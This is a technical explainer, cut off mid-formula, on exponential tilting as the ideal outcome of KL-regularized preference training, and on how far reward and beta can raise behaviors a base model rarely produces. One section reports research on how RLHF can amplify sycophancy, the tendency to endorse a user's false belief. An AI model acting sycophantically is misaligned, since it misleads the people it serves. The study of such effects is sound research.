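# Can exponential tilting create behaviors to which a base language model gives near-zero probability?

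## What is exponential tilting, and how does it arise in training?

Exponential tilting turns one probability distribution into another using a score for each outcome. It multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of its score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Outcomes with high scores gain probability at the expense of the rest. Tilting matters for language models because it is what a standard kind of training on human preferences would ideally produce.

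A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of writing, which yields the base model. Some of the continuations it can produce are ones nobody wants from an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant. Its training data contain many common programming mistakes and perhaps only a little excellent code, but the developer wants it to write excellent code. Preference training, which uses judgments about which of two responses is better, is meant to make the model favor such code. But if the ideal outcome of this training is an exponential tilt, it reweights what the model could already do, and a behavior whose probability starts close to zero may stay there.

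### From tokens to behaviors

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly. If each token in a 100-token response has probability one half, the response has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that neural language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, but the probabilities of whole sequences can be "astronomically small". Nearly every long response that a model produces therefore had a near-zero probability before it was sampled.

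Rarity should therefore be measured for a behavior rather than for a single response. A behavior is a set of responses that share some property, such as declining a request or recommending a religious tradition, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) uses a simple model in which K different bad outputs share a total probability ε equally. If ε is 0.01 and K is one million, each bad output has probability 10⁻⁸, but the behavior appears on average once in a hundred responses. A behavior's probability also depends on the prompt and on which responses are counted as examples of it.

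### A reward from pairwise choices

People can often say which of two answers is better when they could not put a number on either. Preference training therefore usually starts from pairs. As Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure, developers sample two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeler picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these picks to a score r, the reward:

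P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response doesn't change them, so a reward doesn't measure how good a response is in absolute terms. Zhao adds that the score is an extrapolation away from the labeled comparisons. This is a problem for rare behaviors, because if no labeler ever saw an example of a behavior, the reward model can only extrapolate its reward.

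### The objective and its solution

It might seem natural to train the language model for the highest expected reward and stop there. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what is wrong with this: the optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response (or on several, if they tie), even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A learned reward also contains errors, which unrestrained training can exploit. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Write ref(y) for the reference model's probability of response y to some given prompt, and q(y) for the trained model's. The objective is

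J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β · KL(q ‖ ref), where KL(q ‖ ref) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / ref(y))

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over the trained model's own responses. β sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for departing from the reference. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger β keeps the model nearer its starting point, leaving it less freedom to increase reward. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Training software can therefore apply the penalty token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, while the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response.

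The best possible q follows in a few lines of algebra.

1. Put both terms under one sum: J(q) = Σ q(y) [r(y) − β ln(q(y) / ref(y))].
2. Take out −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, using r(y)/β = ln exp(r(y)/β). This gives J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The quantities ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not in general sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution: **tilt(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z**.
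4. In terms of this distribution, J(q) = −β · KL(q ‖ tilt) + β ln Z.
5. Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The maximum is therefore at q = tilt, where J equals β ln Z.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, respectively. Let β be 0.5.

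| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.732 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.001 | 2 | 54.60 | 0.055 | 0.03 |

The products sum to Z = 1.686, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Response C has the highest reward and the largest relative increase in probability, about 32-fold, but its final probability is only 3% because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. A model that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.001), about 3.45, for a total of −1.45. The reference model scores 0.10. The tilted distribution scores 0.26, the highest possible for any distribution over the three responses.

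Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every possible response, but reweighting samples can approximate the tilt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model, and treats the result as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

When a model generates one token at a time, tilting the distribution over whole responses multiplies the reference probability of each next token by a look-ahead factor. This factor is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's completions after that token, divided by the same average before it. A token becomes more likely when it tends to lead to high-reward completions, even if the token itself earns no reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works this out for a simplified source in which each token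 depends only on the previous one and rewards add up over adjacent pairs. In that case, a recursion backward from the last token gives the look-ahead terms.

### Direct preference optimization

The training method in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the same solution and reads it in the other direction. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

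r(y) = β ln(tilt(y) / ref(y)) + β ln Z

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the β ln Z term cancels. The preference probability can then be written in terms of the language model and the reference model alone. DPO adjusts the language model to make the labelers' choices probable under that expression. It needs no separate reward model and does not sample from the language model during training.

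Older pipelines aim for the same tilted distribution, but they fit a reward model and then run a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO). Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the tilted form follows from the objective, not from the choice of algorithm. A given algorithm may not reach that distribution exactly, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical methods optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective.

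### Tilting as addition

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. For any two responses a and b, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it,

ln(tilt(a) / tilt(b)) = ln(ref(a) / ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

Z cancels again. In the example above, the log probability ratio of C to A starts at ln(0.001/0.90) = −6.80, and the reward gap of 2 adds 2/0.5 = 4, which raises it to −2.80. When two responses have equal rewards, the second term is zero, so their probability ratio is the same as under the reference model for any β.

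GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a toy problem with two high-reward regions. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05; the second had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two tilted probabilities are equal when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained distributions switched from favoring the first region to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

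The same addition works for behaviors. The log-odds of a behavior with probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), here always in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If every response in the behavior has one reward and every alternative has another, the tilt adds exactly the reward gap divided by β. It makes no difference whether the behavior consists of one response or a million. When rewards vary within the two groups, the added amount is

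ln(average of exp(r/β) within the behavior) − ln(average of exp(r/β) outside it)

with both averages taken under the reference model. Treat C as a behavior and A and B together as its alternatives. Its log-odds start at −6.91, the tilt adds 3.51, and they end at −3.40, which is the 3% in the table. The addition falls short of 4 because one of the alternatives, B, also earns some reward.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. The tilt divides this gap by β and adds it to the base model's log-odds for the same two responses. If labelers prefer one response 73% of the time, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by e (about 2.7) at β = 1 and by about 7.4 at β = 0.5. How far a rare behavior can rise therefore depends on its starting log-odds, the reward gap and β.

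### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the tilt formula as Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its earlier probability (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the tilt, the reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and the tilted model is the posterior. The simplest case is a chat system that must never swear. Multiplying the probability of every clean response by 1 and of every swearing response by 0, then rescaling, is ordinary conditioning on the response being clean, so the clean responses keep their relative probabilities. An exponential reward also reweights responses, but by graded amounts instead of only 0 or 1.

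The analogy to Bayesian updating is imperfect because exp(reward/β) is not the probability of anything that someone observed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* therefore calls this term a "pseudo-likelihood" and the update a generalized Bayes update, and it extends this interpretation to rewards from automatic checks of correctness. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why, in published experiments, expected reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

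Still, this reading shows the central difficulty, which is that a very low prior takes very strong evidence to overcome, and no finite evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. It also separates two ways training can fail. The posterior may be the wrong target, because the reward doesn't capture what people want or because the prior is too low for the evidence to overcome. Or the target may be fine, but the training procedure may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the posterior can even lie outside the set of distributions that the network's architecture can represent.

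### Which model, and which β

The formula applies to the reference model in the penalty term, which is often not the base model. Korbak and colleagues penalize distance from the pretrained model, and Dandapanthula and colleagues also describe tilting a base model. But in the pipeline Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model has already learned to imitate chosen example responses through supervised fine-tuning. When no such model is available, they train one on the preferred responses. Tan and Hong allow the reference to be either a base model or a fine-tuned one.

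The difference can be large. Suppose a base model shows some behavior once in a million responses, and fine-tuning on examples raises that to once in a hundred. A tilt that adds 4 nats to the behavior's log-odds would raise the base model's rate to about one in 18,000, but the fine-tuned model's rate to about 36%. In the second case, fine-tuning produces most of the total increase in log-odds before preference training begins. Fine-tuning can also make a behavior rarer, so that the tilt starts from a lower rate. A limit calculated from a base model's probabilities therefore holds for preference training only if the penalty compares the trained model with that base model.

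The meaning of β also differs between papers. Dandapanthula and colleagues, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* all write the tilt as exp(β · reward), so their β is the reciprocal of the one above, and a larger value means a stronger tilt. The worked example's β of 0.5 would be 2 in their notation.

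## What happens to a response whose starting probability is exactly zero?

If the reference model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the ideal solution also gives it zero, however large its reward. Each tilted probability is ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. With bounded rewards and any β above zero, the exponential is finite and Z is finite and positive, so the tilted probability is zero whenever ref(y) is zero. Tilting adds a finite amount to the response's log-odds, which start at minus infinity and therefore stay there. A behavior has probability zero only if every response in it does.

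The derivation of the tilt divides by ref(y), so it does not cover responses for which ref(y) is zero. Suppose the trained model gives a response a probability of 1%. That response adds 0.01 · ln(0.01/ref(y)) to the KL divergence. The term is about 0.18 if the reference probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and about 2.3 if it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero, and at zero it is infinite. No finite reward can offset an infinite penalty, so the best distribution gives such a response zero probability. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, state the general result in terms of a model's support, the set of responses with probability above zero. For bounded rewards, the tilt is the only optimum, and any model that puts probability outside the reference's support has an infinite KL divergence.

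Direct preference optimization has the same restriction. As Zhao points out, its loss compares the trained model's odds between two responses with the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives the preferred response zero probability, the log of that response's starting odds is minus infinity, and the loss has no usable value.

### Weakening the penalty

A smaller β gives a stronger tilt, but no positive β can raise the probability of a response that starts at exactly zero. We can illustrate this by adding a fourth response, D, to the earlier three-response example. D has the highest reward, 3, and a reference probability of zero.

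| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilt at β = 0.5 | Tilt at β = 0.25 | Tilt at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.000002 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.001 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.996 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As β falls, response C goes from one in a thousand to near certainty, while D stays at zero. The factor exp(reward gap/β) grows without limit, but it can't raise odds that start at zero. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution therefore approaches the reference model restricted to the highest-reward responses it can produce, rescaled with their relative probabilities unchanged. This is why the distribution concentrates on C rather than D.

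Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this limit for a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. In one of his examples, three valid outputs have base probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two invalid ones have 0.25 each. In the limit, the valid outputs have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, exactly twice their starting values, and the invalid ones have zero. Most of this change has already happened at β = 0.2, where the two invalid outputs have a combined probability below 1%.

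Setting β to exactly zero removes the penalty and leaves only the expected reward. As Dymetman points out, a model that always repeats one valid output then scores as well as one that keeps the base model's variety. The objective also no longer excludes responses to which the reference model gives zero probability. In the table's example, the best model with no penalty always answers D.

This case matters in practice because, as Dymetman notes, some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty. If such training still cannot produce D, the cause must be the training process, not the objective.

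### The support-preservation theorem

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker gives each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. According to their Theorem 2.2, a correct response with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero throughout training, so the trained model's support on correct responses is a subset of the base model's.

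Their proof is by induction. Training begins at the base model, so the two supports are initially identical. Suppose a response has probability zero at some later step. The standard algorithms compute each update from responses that the current model generates. The model never generates this one, so it contributes nothing to the update, and Wu and colleagues conclude that its probability stays zero. The same reasoning applies at every following step.

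The argument assumes that training starts from the base model and that every training response comes from the current model, with no outside demonstrations. It also assumes that some responses have a probability of exactly zero, and that training never changes the probability of a response it never samples.

That last assumption can fail, because the same parameters produce the probabilities of many responses. Suppose a toy model makes each response's probability proportional to its score, with negative scores treated as zero. Response A has a fixed score of 1, B has a score of θ, and C has a score of θ − 0.2. The adjustable parameter θ starts at 0.1, so C starts with zero probability. If only B earns a reward and there is no penalty, training raises θ. Once θ passes 0.2, C has a positive probability even though training never sampled it. The theorem holds when no parameter update can make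 a zero probability positive, for instance when the software bans a token.

With unlimited independent tries, a model eventually solves any problem for which its probability of a correct response is above zero, and never solves the others. Wu and colleagues draw the corollary that if training cannot enlarge the support, the trained model can't solve more problems than the base model when both have unlimited tries.

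### Where exact zeros occur

Standard language models do not assign exact zeros. The network's last layer gives each token i a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every finite sequence, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros rarely hold in practice for this reason, and Dymetman assumes that the base model can produce everything. The theorem, taken literally, therefore hardly ever applies. Its corollary is also trivial when there are no exact zeros, because with unlimited tries both models solve every problem that has a correct answer of finite length.

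Zeros do arise in the software around the network, most commonly from truncated sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the first two and discards the others, along with every response that would have continued from them.

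Wu and colleagues tested their models with this setting, 0.95, and a temperature of 0.6. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, the leading token in this example rises to about 98.5% and the sampler discards all the others. A response that never appears in such a test may therefore still have a positive probability under the model, because the sampler alone may have set it to zero.

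Truncation has no effect on training if developers apply it only when they test or deploy the model. If they also use it to generate training responses, the discarded responses don't appear, so they can't earn a reward directly. But the updates still act on the full softmax probabilities, and a discarded token can return later if its probability rises relative to other tokens. The penalty also stays finite as long as the software computes it from the full probabilities of both models. The strict result applies only if the developers treat the truncated distribution as the reference.

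A length limit is more restrictive. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models had to finish within 32,000 tokens. If training has such a limit, a longer response is cut off before its ending can earn a reward. This could exclude a very long proof, but probably not the expression of a value, which usually takes only a sentence or two.

Rounding also produces zeros, but they seldom matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a token whose score is about 104 below the highest score has a probability so small that the computer stores it as zero. A long response's probability can also round to zero even when each token is fairly likely, since 200 tokens with probability one half each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Training software normally avoids this problem by adding log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The logarithm of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ is about −139, which a computer can easily store.

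### Reversing the KL divergence

The strict result also depends on which way round the penalty compares the two models. The usual penalty averages the log-ratio over the trained model's responses. The reversed version averages it over the reference model's responses:

KL(ref ‖ q) = Σ ref(y) ln(ref(y) / q(y))

A response with a reference probability of zero now adds nothing to the penalty, so the trained model can use it for free. What becomes infinitely expensive is dropping a response that the reference model does use. (The names are confusing here: in machine learning, "reverse KL" usually means the ordinary penalty, and "forward KL" the one just given.)

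GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this penalty. It is no longer an exponential tilt. Each response in the reference's support gets the probability

β · ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant that normally makes the probabilities sum to one. If some response in the support already has the highest reward available anywhere, all the probability stays inside the support. The exception needs two conditions. A better response must exist outside the support, and the formula's probabilities must sum to less than one when Λ equals that response's reward. The better response then gets whatever is left over.

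In the four-response example, D meets both conditions at β = 0.5. Setting Λ to D's reward of 3 gives A a probability of 0.15, B about 0.025 and C 0.0005. These add up to about 0.18, so D gets the remaining 0.82, compared with zero under the usual penalty. If β is above about 2.85, no probability is left over, and D gets zero under the reversed penalty as well.

Even when the optimum includes D, training may not find it, because a model that learns from its own samples has to produce D first. The case may still arise in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Tang and Munos, note that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, may have estimated the reversed divergence by accident. A developer therefore needs to check which penalty the code computes before applying the zero-probability result.

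### From exact support to effective support

A response with a tiny probability can be missing from training, just like one with probability zero. Shu and colleagues study a method in which developers sample a fixed set of responses from the reference model once, weight each by exp(r/β)/Z, and train the model to imitate the weighted set. In the running example, 100 samples miss response C about 90% of the time. The best distribution over the sampled responses then falls short of the full optimum by β ln(1/m), where m is the share of the tilted distribution that the sampled responses cover.

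At β = 0.5 the best possible score falls only slightly, from 0.261 to 0.245, because the tilt gives C only 3% of the probability. At β = 0.1 the tilt gives C almost all of the probability, and the best score falls from 1.31 to 0.77. Further passes over the same samples do not help, as Shu and colleagues stress, because C is not among them.

The effective support is therefore what matters in practice. It consists of the responses or behaviors likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues define a version of it, called empirical support, as the correct responses with probability above some cutoff ε. They base the cutoff on the chance that N independent samples all miss a response of probability p, which is (1 − p)ᴺ. If all N samples miss it, p is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. For 8,192 samples, the cutoff is about 0.00037, or one in 2,700.

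Such a cutoff, like rarity, makes sense for behaviors but not for single long responses. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues count questions, and they consider a question within a model's reach if any sampled response solves it.

A tilt can expand a model's effective support, though not its exact support. Suppose a behavior has a probability of one in 10,000, so a batch of 1,000 samples has about a 10% chance of containing it. If the ideal solution adds 4 nats to the behavior's log-odds, its probability rises to about 0.54%, and a batch of the same size has a more than 99% chance of containing it. But training that learns from the model's own samples starts with the original probability, so its first batch of that size has about a 90% chance of containing no example of the behavior to reward.

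## How much can reward and β raise a rare behavior?

Tilting can raise the probability of any behavior whose starting probability is above zero. How far it rises depends on β and on how much more reward the behavior earns than its alternatives. The tilt changes the behavior's log-odds by the log of the average of exp(r/β) within the behavior, minus the log of the same average outside it.

Suppose all rewards for the prompt lie between a lowest value, r_min, and a highest value, r_max. The first average cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), and the second cannot fall below exp(r_min/β). The tilt therefore adds at most

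**(r_max − r_min) / β**

nats. It adds exactly this much when every response in the behavior earns the highest reward and every alternative earns the lowest. If G stands for this largest gap, a behavior that starts at probability p ends at no more than

p · exp(G/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(G/β))

For rewards of 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues derive this expression as the exact probability of a correct answer after the tilt. With G = 1 and β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds by at most e^10, or about 22,000. A behavior's probability can then rise from one in a million to about 2%, or from one in a billion to about one in 45,000.

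Training can also settle at a log-odds shift of G/β. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as moving probability between good and bad responses. In that model, a KL penalty on the two groups pulls the log-odds back toward the reference value at a rate of β times the distance they have moved. If the reward pushes them away at a constant rate G, the two effects cancel at a distance of G/β, so halving β doubles the distance.

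### The reward gap needed to reach 50%

At a probability of 50% the log-odds are zero, so the tilt must add exactly what the behavior lacks at the start. If all its alternatives earn the same reward, the behavior needs an advantage over them of

β · ln((1 − p)/p)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of G means labelers prefer the higher-reward response at odds of exp(G) to 1. The preference odds needed are therefore ((1 − p)/p)^β, or about (1/p)^β when p is small.

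| Starting probability | Log-odds needed (nats) | Preference odds at β = 1 | Reward gap at β = 0.1 | Preference odds at β = 0.1 | Preference odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 10⁶ to 1 | 1.38 | 4 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 10⁹ to 1 | 2.07 | 8 to 1 | 1.23 to 1 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 69.1 | 10³⁰ to 1 | 6.91 | 1,000 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

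Whether a rare behavior needs an extreme reward to become common depends mostly on β. At β = 1, labelers would have to prefer a one-in-a-billion behavior by odds of about a billion to one, which no panel could demonstrate. At β = 0.1, only eight in nine labelers need to prefer it, and at β = 0.01, a preference rate of 55% is enough.

Human error roughly limits the reward gap that direct comparisons can support. If labelers pick the wrong response 1% of the time, they prefer one response to another by at most 99 to 1, which is a reward gap of 4.6. At β = 1, this gap raises a behavior's probability to 50% only if it starts at 1% or more. At β = 0.1, a starting probability of about 10⁻²⁰ is enough. Chaining comparisons can produce a larger gap. If A beats B at 99 to 1 and B beats C at 99 to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead of C at 9,801 to 1, even if nobody compared A with C.

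Most of the increase in log-odds needed to make a rare behavior common occurs while the behavior is still too rare to notice. A one-in-a-billion behavior needs 20.7 nats to reach 50% and only 4.6 more to reach 99%. If its reward is 2 higher than that of its alternatives, its final probability is one in 45,000 at β = 0.2, 33% at β = 0.1, and 99% at β = 0.08. A developer who tested the model at β = 0.2 would have had little warning of the higher probabilities at lower β. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that reward training can produce seemingly sudden changes because probability moves quickly once the reward gap divided by β makes up for the behavior's initial disadvantage.

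### What published values of β allow

β is measured on the same scale as the reward. Doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the tilt unchanged, so a published β means little without the range of the rewards. That range is easiest to state for automatic checkers, whose rewards of 0 and 1 make the largest gap 1 and the bound 1/β.

The values of β in recent reports vary widely. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with β = 0.1. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GX-Chen and colleagues call that value commonly used. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives a fixed value of 0.05 for the public training code open-instruct. He also lists recent systems whose developers dropped the penalty, including the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 and the terminal-agent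 recipe TMax.

| Source of the setting | β | Most that a gap of 1 can add | Lowest starting probability that can reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comedy of Estimators* | 0.1 | 10 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| open-instruct, in Lambert | 0.05 | 20 nats | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GSM8K | 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, in Lambert | none | no limit | anything above zero |

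A thousand nats would bring one particular 1,400-token response, in which each token has probability one half, to even odds against all other responses. At such settings, the objective is no longer the practical limit, and the difficulty of finding the behavior in the first place matters more.

However, developers cannot always make β very small. According to Lambert, a small penalty made collapses during training less severe in TMax but lowered the reward, and the team chose not to use it. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty from a GRPO baseline made the error grow during training when reward came only at the end of a response.

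The published number can also misstate the strength of the tilt, for several reasons:

- **Rescaled rewards.** The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* standardizes the rewards within each group of responses to a prompt: it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the gap becomes 2 or more. When only 1% of responses succeed, it is about 10.
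- **Averaged penalties.** A penalty applied token by token grows in total with the length of the response. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, divides the total by the number of tokens. If the training code does this without dividing the reward term as well, a β of 0.1 on 500-token responses acts like 0.0002.
- **Moving references.** The same GRPO baseline has a β of 0.04, but its penalty compares the model with the version that generated the current batch. That restrains each update and sets no fixed limit on the distance from the original model.
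- **Biased estimates.** Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that one way of adding such an estimate to the loss gives biased gradients, in which case training does not aim exactly at the tilt for the stated β.

Learned reward models have no standard range. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model against a public reward model, the average score rose from 10.94 to 14.80 with one algorithm and to 15.56 with another. These are averages over many prompts, so two responses to the same prompt may well differ by more. A gap of 4 on this scale would add 40 nats at β = 0.1, enough to raise a behavior's probability from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 50%. At β = 1 it would add only 4 nats, so the behavior would have to start at about 2% to reach 50%.

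### When a common alternative earns the same reward

The bound assumes that the rare behavior has a higher reward than everything else, but other responses often have the same reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at any β, so, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress, weakening the penalty does not favor the rarer one.

The rarer response can still gain in absolute terms, but only slightly. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of the reference model's answers to a problem, and one answer in a million is correct and uses an unusual method. The formula of Wu and colleagues multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor,

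exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β))

where c is the initial probability of a correct answer, here 0.1. However small β becomes, this factor stays below 1/c, which is 10. The unusual method can never rise above one in 100,000. If it alone had earned the reward, a β of 0.07 would have brought it to about 62%.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both answers equally if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer almost every time. In most runs that answer was 1, which the original model already favored. In the ideal solution, equal rewards should preserve the original ratio between the two answers, which explains why training did not favor the rarer one. But unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process must have added to the imbalance for one answer to nearly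 disappear.

For value expressions, this means that training can change the ratio between two kinds of advice only if the reward model scores them differently. If labelers as a group like both equally, perhaps because a minority's strong preference for one offsets the majority's weaker preference for the other, the tilt leaves the ratio unchanged.

A small β weakens the penalty, so even trivial differences in reward become decisive. This makes it easier to instill a rare behavior, whether on purpose or by mistake. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A learned reward contains errors, and at β = 0.01, an error of 0.21 in favor of a one-in-a-billion behavior is enough to raise its probability to 50%.

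### When a few alternatives earn much more

A behavior can earn more than its alternatives on average and still become rarer. This is because the tilt compares averages of exp(r/β), known as exponential moments, and a few very high rewards can dominate such an average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse a user's false belief, and shows that a behavior becomes more likely if and only if its exponential moment is larger than that of its alternatives. Comparing average rewards gives the right answer when β is large compared with the rewards, because exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, but it may not at smaller β.

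In a numerical version of their counterexample, a behavior starts at 1% probability and always earns a reward of 1. Its alternatives earn 3 one time in a thousand and 0 otherwise, so their average reward is 0.003.

| β | Change in log-odds (nats) | Final probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.98 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | +1.66 | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.34% |
| 0.1 | −13.1 | 0.000002% |

As the penalty weakens, the behavior first becomes more common and then less common, and below a β of about 0.29 it is rarer than in the base model. At β = 0.1, the exceptional alternatives have almost all the probability. A behavior that becomes more common in a trial run at a moderate β can therefore become rarer in a run with a weaker penalty.

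The same sensitivity can also make a behavior more common. Suppose 90% of the responses that express it have rewards 1 higher than the alternatives, and the other 10% have rewards 10 lower. Labelers would prefer the behavior in about 66% of comparisons, yet its average reward is 0.1 below that of the alternatives. (Shapira and colleagues prove that preference rates and average rewards can conflict in this way however high the preference rate is.) A very weak tilt makes this behavior slightly rarer. At β = 0.5 the tilt adds 1.9 nats, because the exponential gives the low-reward responses almost no weight. The behavior becomes more common, and almost all the responses that express it are the high-reward ones.

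In practice, the average reward gap can still help predict whether tilting makes a behavior more common. Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing a user's mistaken belief from the SycophancyEval test set. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, agreement became more frequent on the prompts where it had the higher average score and less frequent on the others. Tilting with a single reward model can therefore make the same behavior more common on some prompts and less common on others.

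One of their remarks needs a qualification for rare behaviors. The change in a behavior's probability is

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the exponential moments of the behavior and its alternatives. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when p(1 − p) is close to zero. That is true of weak tilts. Under a strong one, the remaining factor can grow to nearly 1/p and cancel the small p. The one-in-a-billion behavior that reached 99% at β = 0.08 is such a case.

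### Rewards without a maximum

The limit of G/β also requires a maximum reward, but nobody sets one in advance for a learned reward. How much tilting can raise a rare behavior then depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare among the reference model's responses.

If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the exponential average is finite, and its logarithm is

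μ/β + σ²/(2β²)

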